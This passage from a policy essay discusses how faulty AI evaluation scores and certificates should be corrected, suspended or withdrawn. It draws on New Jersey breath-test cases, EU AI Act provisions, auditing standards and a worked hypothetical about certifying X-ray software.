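The state used a machine called the Alcotest, which officers had to recalibrate every six months. They filled a container with an alcohol solution, heated it to about 34°C to imitate human breath, and checked the temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards. An expert testified that an undetected error of one degree would shift the machine's readings by 7%. A shift that large could make an innocent driver appear guilty.

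A state police officer, Marc Dennis, allegedly skipped the thermometer and falsely certified that he had used it. The Attorney General's office identified 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated. The state argued that the results were still reliable because two other temperature probes would have caught any problem. But Draeger, the machine's manufacturer, had made and calibrated both probes. If its laboratory had used the wrong temperature, both probes could have given the same wrong reading. The scientist who designed the procedure had included the thermometer to guard against this kind of shared error.

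In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that the results were inadmissible. The state had to show that the method was reliable, and although every measurement has some uncertainty, nobody knew how much these had. The court did not find that any particular reading was wrong. It overturned the conviction of Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty solely because of her reading and had since died.

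The ruling gave the other people affected a chance to challenge their convictions. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019) put the number of cases with a guilty finding at more than 13,000 and appointed a retired judge to manage them. The state had to notify everyone affected. Because it had waited about a year to do so, the court relaxed the usual five-year limit on challenging a conviction. A similar rule would be fair for AI evaluations, so that an evaluator's delay in giving notice does not use up the time users have to respond.

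Even with police and court records, the state did not reach everyone. In 2018 police arrested Thomas Zingis for drunk driving, and prosecutors wanted a heavier sentence because of a 2012 conviction. They argued that the 2012 conviction must be sound because Zingis had never received a notice about Dennis's machines. But a retired judge later found that the state had not identified everyone affected and had not fully notified the people it was supposed to.

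In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created a procedure that doesn't depend on the state's list. The state must publish its records of Dennis's calibrations and a spreadsheet of 236,664 breath tests with personal details removed. Before a court imposes a heavier sentence based on a conviction from the relevant years, the prosecutor must look up which machine the police used for the earlier test. The defendant then gets a reasonable time to decide whether to challenge the old conviction.

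A public lookup would be even more useful for AI, since a leaderboard has no list of its users. If every score were published with the version of the grader that produced it, users could check whether a known fault affected that version. Without such a lookup, people may mistakenly assume, as the New Jersey prosecutors did, that a result is sound because nobody has warned them about it.

### Corrections that don't reach users

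A correction can be published without reaching those who use the original. Sébastien Gracia's *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* examines this problem. Gracia took official corrections to EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers, and searched for the uncorrected versions in four public datasets used to train language models.

| Official corrections searched | Dataset | Uncorrected versions found |
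|---|---|---|
| 2,082 corrections to EU laws | A collection of legal texts | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| 1,764 corrections to EU laws | French and Italian web pages | At least 124 (7.0%) |
| 2,321 corrections to internet standards | A sample of English web pages | At least 60 (2.6%) |
| 38,422 retracted papers | A collection of scientific papers | About 12,200, of which 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection |

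The legal collection contains laws as first published, and Gracia found no official corrections in the parts he checked, which explains the startling first figure. The web figures are better evidence of how errors spread, because other people had copied the faulty passages, and 113 of the 124 faulty legal passages were on sites outside the EU's own. The figure for internet standards falls from 60 to 2 if the study uses the date each correction was last updated instead of the date someone reported the error.

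Many of the errors matter. Of 100 errors sampled at random from the legal collection, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. For example, the French version of one directive originally required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, but the correct period was two years.

Gracia then asked five language models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind. Neither version appeared in 57% of the answers. When the models gave one, it was the wrong version 45% of the time (interval 31% to 60%), which is about what guessing would produce. This doesn't prove that the training data caused the mistakes. In a separate comparison, a model trained on legal texts did not prefer the uncorrected wording more often than the model it was built from.

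The study has other weaknesses. An AI model did the reading and judging, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia reports that six of the study's quality controls failed. He also co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool. But the broad finding doesn't depend on fine judgements, and a check with a different method supports it. Of 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, an index of research, 212 received citations at least a year after retraction. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so people who looked up those papers there could have seen the warning.

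An evaluator can't count on people checking for corrections, so it should send the correction directly to everyone it knows has used the result, starting with developers, regulators and the sites that copy its scores. For everyone else, it can attach the correction to the data, as Liu proposed for HAL.

### Good faith and undeserved gains

A party relies on a result in good faith if it doesn't know about the error and has no strong reason to suspect one. It seems right not to penalize such a party for believing the evaluator. If an agency approved a model based on a score of 65 that is later corrected to 55, nobody should accuse the agency of having broken its own rules when it approved the model.

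That protection should cover the past and a reasonable period after the notice. A customer might need a few months to test another model and end a contract. But a correction that calls for more protection should take effect at once, even though the agency did nothing wrong by approving the model.

Deciding what to do about parties that gained from the error is harder. The College Board let 613 students keep their inflated scores, but its reasons don't apply well to AI. Students could not retake the exam in time, whereas an evaluator can often re-grade or rerun a model. Correcting only the scores that are too low also creates a new bias. Suppose ten models all deserve a score of 60, and a fault gives five of them 55 and the other five 65. The average is still 60. If the evaluator raises only the low scores, the average becomes 62.5, and five models still appear better than the rest. A leaderboard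 should therefore correct scores in both directions.

A developer that won customers through an inflated score it had no reason to doubt should probably keep the revenue. Its customers received a working product, and it would be nearly impossible to tell which of them bought it because of the score. Prizes and bonuses that depended directly on the score are easier to trace, so the parties can agree in advance to recalculate them if the score changes.

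A developer has no good claim to what it gained from an error if it knew about the error, or if it keeps advertising the old score after receiving a correction. A developer that can read the answer key can't so easily plead ignorance of a fault in it. OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's solutions, but the benchmark's faults mostly lowered scores, and there is no evidence that OpenAI kept quiet about one that helped its models. To avoid suspicion, the owner of a test could promise to report any fault within a fixed time of finding it, whichever model the fault favours.

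## How a certificate is suspended or withdrawn

When a developer keeps advertising a score after a correction, its customers can still decide whether to keep using the product. They may not have that choice if the product loses a certificate that the law requires. A hospital, for example, may have to stop using its diagnostic software, however well it works.

Whether the hospital should have to stop using the system depends on what the certifier found. If the system breaks the rules, the certifier has a reason to withdraw the certificate. If the test was faulty, the certifier has lost evidence that the system complies but hasn't learned that it doesn't.

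Suppose that 80% of systems that apply for a certificate comply with the rules, and that the test passes 95% of those and 10% of the others. A system that passes has a 97% chance of complying. If the certifier learns that the grader would have passed anything, the pass is no longer evidence of compliance, and the chance falls to 80%. The risk that the system doesn't comply rises from under 3% to 20%, but the system is still four times as likely to comply as not.

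If the grader instead rejected correct answers, the existing certificates can stand, and the certifier should offer to retest the applicants it turned away.

### Withdrawal, suspension or a deadline

When a certifier no longer has valid evidence for a certificate, it can withdraw the certificate automatically, suspend it until the system has taken a new test, or leave it valid and set a deadline for the system to pass one.

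| Response | Safety | Fairness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic withdrawal | Use stops at once | The holder looks as if it had failed | Service ends until a new application succeeds |
| Suspension pending a new test | Use stops at once | Nobody judges the system yet, but the holder bears the cost of the stoppage | Service stops for as long as the retest takes |
| Continued validity with a deadline | A system that may not comply stays in use | The holder keeps what it earned in good faith | Service continues |

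It seems right to suspend a certificate during the retest and withdraw it only if the holder fails the new test, refuses to take it or misses the deadline, or if nobody can test the system again. The best argument for automatic withdrawal is that a certificate is a statement by the certifier, which can no longer support it. An automatic rule also leaves no discretion to a certifier that wants to protect a paying client. But suspension stops people from using the system just as effectively, and withdrawal during the retest adds only a public mark of failure and the cost of a fresh application.

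The choice between suspension and a deadline depends on the harm each could cause. If there is a 20% chance that the system doesn't comply, suspension is better only when the weekly harm from using a noncompliant system is more than five times the weekly loss from doing without the system. That loss includes more than the developer's revenue. If the software helps doctors spot strokes, for example, patients may die while it is switched off.

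Suspension disrupts customers more when the error is shared. Customers can switch if one product loses its certificate, but if all twelve products on a market passed the same faulty test, suspending them all leaves no certified alternative. All twelve also need retesting at the same time. A laboratory that can test two products a month will take six months, so it should start with the products that could do the most harm.

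A certifier can often avoid the choice by restricting the certificate. For example, the certifier might still let clinics use the software to sort X-rays by urgency, but no longer let them rely on it without a doctor's check. This keeps most of the software's benefit if it works well and reduces the harm if it doesn't.

### Which systems need a certificate under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some high-risk AI systems to have a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics and recruitment. Providers (the companies that put a system on the market) assess most Annex III systems themselves, so these systems have no certificate to suspend or withdraw. The exception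 is biometric systems, though their providers can sometimes avoid an outside assessment by following official standards.

The main requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because countries had been slow to set up their systems for assessing AI. A shortage of notified bodies would also be a problem after a shared error, because many providers would need a new assessment at once.

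These certificates do not cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. The Commission supervises those models directly, and developers that sign the Code of Practice have a separate duty to update their risk reports. An error in a model's hacking score could trigger that duty without affecting any certificate. A certificate is at risk only if a provider built the model into a high-risk system and used the faulty test to show that the system complies.

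### What a notified body must do under Article 44

The rule on withdrawal is in the European Commission's *Article 44*, which puts a plain-language summary above the legal text. In the summary, a notified body "can" suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate. The legal text makes this a duty, with the following steps:

1. The notified body finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
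2. It sets the provider a deadline for corrective action. If the provider restores compliance in time, the certificate remains in force.
3. If not, the body suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate, and the measure has to be proportionate.
4. The body gives its reasons, and the provider can appeal.

If the provider can repair the defect, the certificate in effect stays valid, with a deadline for the repair. The article sets no maximum length for the deadline or for a suspension. It also doesn't specify who hears the appeal or whether a suspension takes effect while the appeal is pending. If it does, a small company might not survive long enough to win.

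The first step requires a finding about the system, so a fault in the test does not easily satisfy it. On a literal reading, the certificate stands until the notified body retests the system and finds that it falls short. The words "no longer" are also a problem, because a system that passed only because of a faulty grader may never have met the requirements. A court would probably read the words more broadly, since it would be absurd to protect a system because it had never complied.

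Arguably, the notified body could also act before any retest. Article 11 of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the requirements, and Article 11 is itself one of those requirements. If the documentation relies on a worthless test, it no longer demonstrates compliance, and the notified body could find a breach of Article 11 without deciding how well the system works.

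This reading seems the better one because the body could otherwise do nothing about a certificate that had lost its only supporting evidence. Providers can object that it would make every mistake in a long file grounds for losing a certificate, but the principle of proportionality mostly meets that objection. The body can ask for a corrected page if the error is minor. If the error affects a test on which the whole case depended, the body can set a deadline for new results and restrict dangerous uses in the meantime.

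The body can gather new evidence while the certificate stays in force. Under Annex VII of the Act, which sets out the assessment procedure, it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It may also run more tests during its regular audits of a provider it has certified. Without such tests, a fault could stay hidden for years, because certificates last up to five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems before they need a reassessment to be extended.

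### Who has to hear about it

Under Article 45, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, a notified body must tell its national authority whenever it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. It must also tell other notified bodies about these decisions, and report to the authority circumstances that affect its own designation.

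Article 45 also requires bodies that assess the same types of system to share relevant information about negative results, but to share positive results only on request. This makes sense for an ordinary defect, because a provider that has failed with one body may try another. But after a shared measurement error, other bodies most need to know about the positive results that were undeserved.

Suppose one notified body discovers a grading fault and decides to retest its clients without suspending any certificates. It has no refusal, suspension or negative result to report, so Article 45 doesn't clearly require it to warn the others. They could go on for months issuing certificates based on the same test. Notified bodies could close this gap themselves by agreeing to report a confirmed fault in any test that others use, before deciding what to do about their own certificates.

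### When the certifier loses its own authorisation

A faulty test may also raise doubts about the body that relied on it. Using a respected test in good faith hardly suggests incompetence, but ignoring a published warning about the test might.

The rules for such cases have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*. If the national authority has good reason to doubt a notified body, it must investigate, explain its objections and hear the body's reply. In SpringLex's version, *Article 36 Changes to notifications*, an authority that confirms its doubts must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 37*, the Commission must also investigate doubts about a body's competence where necessary. If the Commission confirms them, it asks the country to act, and it can remove the designation itself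 if the country does not.

Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, the body then has 10 days to tell its clients what has happened to its designation. The national authority assesses the effect on existing certificates and reports to the Commission and the other countries within three months. It also orders the body to suspend or withdraw any "unduly issued" certificates. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers a certificate that a careful body issued because of somebody else's faulty grader.

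Other certificates can survive for a time:

| What happened to the body's designation | Conditions for its certificates to stay valid |
|---|---|
| Suspended or restricted | Within a month, the authority confirms that the certificates pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. Alternatively, the body issues no new certificates of the kind concerned, and it or a substitute continues to monitor the old ones. |
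| Withdrawn | The certificates last nine months if the provider's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes over at once and completes its own assessment within 12 months. |

The nine months can run out before the new assessment is due. The text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, therefore lets the national authority extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to "12 months in total". This could mean 12 months including the first nine or 12 months on top of them.

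These rules suit a faulty test better than Article 44 does. They cover cases where nobody has found anything wrong with the system but the assurance behind its certificate has weakened. The certificate stays valid for a limited period, but only if an authority sees no serious danger and someone competent takes over the assessment. A notified body with a faulty test could similarly confirm within a month that continued use is safe and arrange a new test within nine months. If it can't confirm safety within the month, it should restrict or suspend the certificate.

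### Procedures for certifiers and auditors elsewhere

Certifiers outside the AI Act often follow ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under its 2012 edition, a certifier that has confirmed a breach of the certification requirements can:

- continue the certification under conditions, such as closer surveillance
- reduce its scope
- suspend it until the holder has fixed the problem
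- withdraw it.

During a suspension, the certifier must tell the holder what would end it. It must also correct its documents and public information so that nobody thinks the product is certified. People who had no part in the original decision must decide any appeal.

The standard again makes a breach of the requirements the trigger for suspension or withdrawal, so it has much the same gap as Article 44. However, it also requires testing to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that requires laboratories to check earlier results. The certifier is often the laboratory's customer, so it should at least hear about the fault. A certification scheme could close the rest of the gap by adding a contract clause that lets the certifier suspend a certificate when it loses confidence in the evidence.

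Financial auditors already have such a rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, has a standard, AS 2905, for facts that an auditor discovers after signing an opinion but that already existed on the date of the opinion. An undetected grading fault meets that condition, but a later update to the model does not.

The auditor first investigates whether the information is reliable and discusses it with the client. If the information would have changed the opinion, the auditor asks whether anyone who still relies on the accounts, or is likely to, would consider it important. If so, the client should tell those people. If the client can work out the effect quickly, it issues revised accounts with a new opinion, or includes the correction in the next accounts if they are nearly ready. If it can't, it warns people not to rely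 on the old accounts and opinion, and issues revised ones once the investigation is complete.

If the client refuses, the auditor informs the client's board members and acts without the client's consent. It tells the client that the opinion must no longer accompany the accounts, and it notifies the regulators and, where practicable, everyone it knows is relying on the opinion. If the client's refusal to cooperate has kept the auditor from establishing the facts, the auditor can still announce that, if the information is true, people should no longer rely on its opinion.

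AS 2905 therefore lets an auditor withdraw its assurance without claiming that the company is in financial trouble, and AI certifiers need the same option. But a company can keep operating after its auditor withdraws an opinion, although its share price may suffer, whereas a certificate that the law requires also gives permission to operate. So unlike a financial auditor, an AI certifier that withdraws its assurance has to say what users may do in the meantime.

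### Certificates that change with the evidence

Two proposals from 2026 would build such reactions into the certificate itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for "live certification". A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the developer deploys the model. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would get a flag or drop to a lower status until an auditor had reviewed it.

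How often something is reviewed would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, and each new release or serious incident when it happened. Software would monitor settings that change from day to day. Brundage and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

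All of their example conditions concern the company or its system, and a measurement error changes neither. A company could keep the same model and settings for a year while its certificate depended on a faulty grader, and the monitoring software would detect no change. The conditions should therefore include the version of every task set, grader and statistical program that the auditor relied on. A confirmed fault in any of these would then count as a change in the conditions.

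Brundage and colleagues accept that the field hasn't agreed on what should trigger re-certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. A simple rule could be based on METR's scale for problems in a safety argument. A minor issue would be logged, a significant one would lead to a flag on the certificate, and a critical one would lead to its suspension.

The other proposal, in Saparning's *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), is a digital certificate that permits one system to operate for one purpose in one jurisdiction. A regulator could revoke or suspend it if "evidence is found to be inaccurate or incomplete". This covers a faulty test, so the regulator would not need to show that the system itself falls short. The revocation would appear in a public log that regulators, insurers and operators can all check.

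To get the certificate, a system needs five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The lowest score must reach a threshold set for that use, so one faulty test can decide the outcome. A system with scores of 90, 88, 85, 84 and 78 passes a threshold of 75, but would lose the certificate if a correction lowered the last score by five points. The scoring also needs more work, because the rule rewards high scores even for risk. Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a high risk score should count against a system.

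Each certificate contains a hash of the complete record behind it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. A mismatched hash exposes only changes made after the hash was computed, although Saparning claims it would expose a fake audit. If a grader produces a wrong score and the certifier records it faithfully, the hash will still match.

The log would be more useful if the public could search it, as they can with New Jersey's breath tests. If the record behind each certificate names the version of each test used, a regulator can find every certificate that depended on a faulty version. Entries for revoked certificates should stay readable, as do the runs that Mizan's makers retracted.

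Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation, which would also end operators' liability cover. This gives a lot of power to whichever party is most worried. An insurer that expects claims could revoke a certificate over an unconfirmed report and leave a hospital uninsured the same day. It would be safer to let any of these parties mark a certificate as "under review" while insurance continues, but to let only the certifier or a regulator suspend or withdraw it.

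### One faulty test and two certifiers

In Saparning's system, countries could set different thresholds while using the same tests and evidence. Developers would not have to repeat the tests in every country, but one measurement error would affect every country at once. A hypothetical case shows what the certifiers could do about such an error.

A program detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Countries A and B each have a certifier, and both relied on the same laboratory test of 1,000 X-rays from patients with the condition. The program detected the condition in 930. Country A requires a detection rate of at least 90%. Country B is stricter and requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 90%. The program met both requirements.

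**Notice.** The laboratory then finds that for 60 of the X-rays, its grader compared the reference answer with itself and recorded a success whatever the program had done. The program succeeded on 870 of the other 940. Its true score on the test is therefore between 87% and 93%, so nobody can tell whether it meets either requirement. The laboratory informs both certifiers of the error on the same day and identifies the affected X-rays. Each certifier marks its certificate as under review and tells the developer and every hospital on its list.

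Two certifiers with the same evidence about the same program can reasonably make different decisions about suspension if the program is used differently in their countries. In country A, the program only sorts X-rays by urgency, and a doctor reads all of them within hours, so the certifier leaves the certificate valid and gives the developer 30 days to provide a corrected result. In country B, some clinics rely on the program overnight, with no doctor to check it. A missed case there could be fatal, so the certifier suspends the certificate and asks those clinics to send their X-rays to an on-call doctor.

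The laboratory has to run the program again on the 60 X-rays because it did not keep the original answers. Both certifiers send observers, who confirm that the program is the version the hospitals use. Before the repaired grader scores the retest, the observers check it with some answers they know to be wrong. The program detects 45 of the 60.

| Evidence | Detected | Score | 95% interval | Country A's rule | Country B's rule |
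|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 930 of 1,000 | 93.0% | 91.4% to 94.6% | Met | Met |
| After the retest | 915 of 1,000 | 91.5% | 89.8% to 93.2% | Met | Not met |
| With 1,000 more X-rays | 1,835 of 2,000 | 91.8% | 90.5% to 93.0% | Met | Met |

The certifier in country A confirms its certificate and publishes the corrected score. In country B, the interval now extends slightly below 90%. The certifier there could withdraw the certificate, but the program's score is still above 90%, and the interval is wide partly because the test was small. It keeps the suspension in place and orders a test on 1,000 new X-rays. It also announces that this test will be the last, since a developer that may repeat a test until it passes will eventually pass by chance. The program detects 920 of the new X-rays, and the certifier lifts the suspension. If the combined result had fallen short, the certifier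 would have withdrawn the certificate, this time because the program had failed to meet the requirement.

The case is harder if country C has no certifier of its own and recognises country A's certificate, and its clinics use the program overnight, as clinics in country B do. If country C automatically follows country A, its clinics will keep using the program without a doctor's check while nobody knows whether it works well enough. Country C would do better to accept the corrected evidence from country A but decide for itself what clinics may do during the review.

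Few countries seem ready for such cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) have relatively stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The indicator combines all three, so a country that does well on one could still get a low rating. The assessment uses only public information, so it may miss private agreements between certifiers.

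The World Internet Conference suggests that countries start by comparing methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. That order makes sense because a country that recognises a foreign certificate also accepts the test behind it, including any faults. A recognition agreement should at least require the certifier to warn the other country about a faulty test on the same day it warns its own certificate holders, without waiting to decide whether to suspend any certificates.
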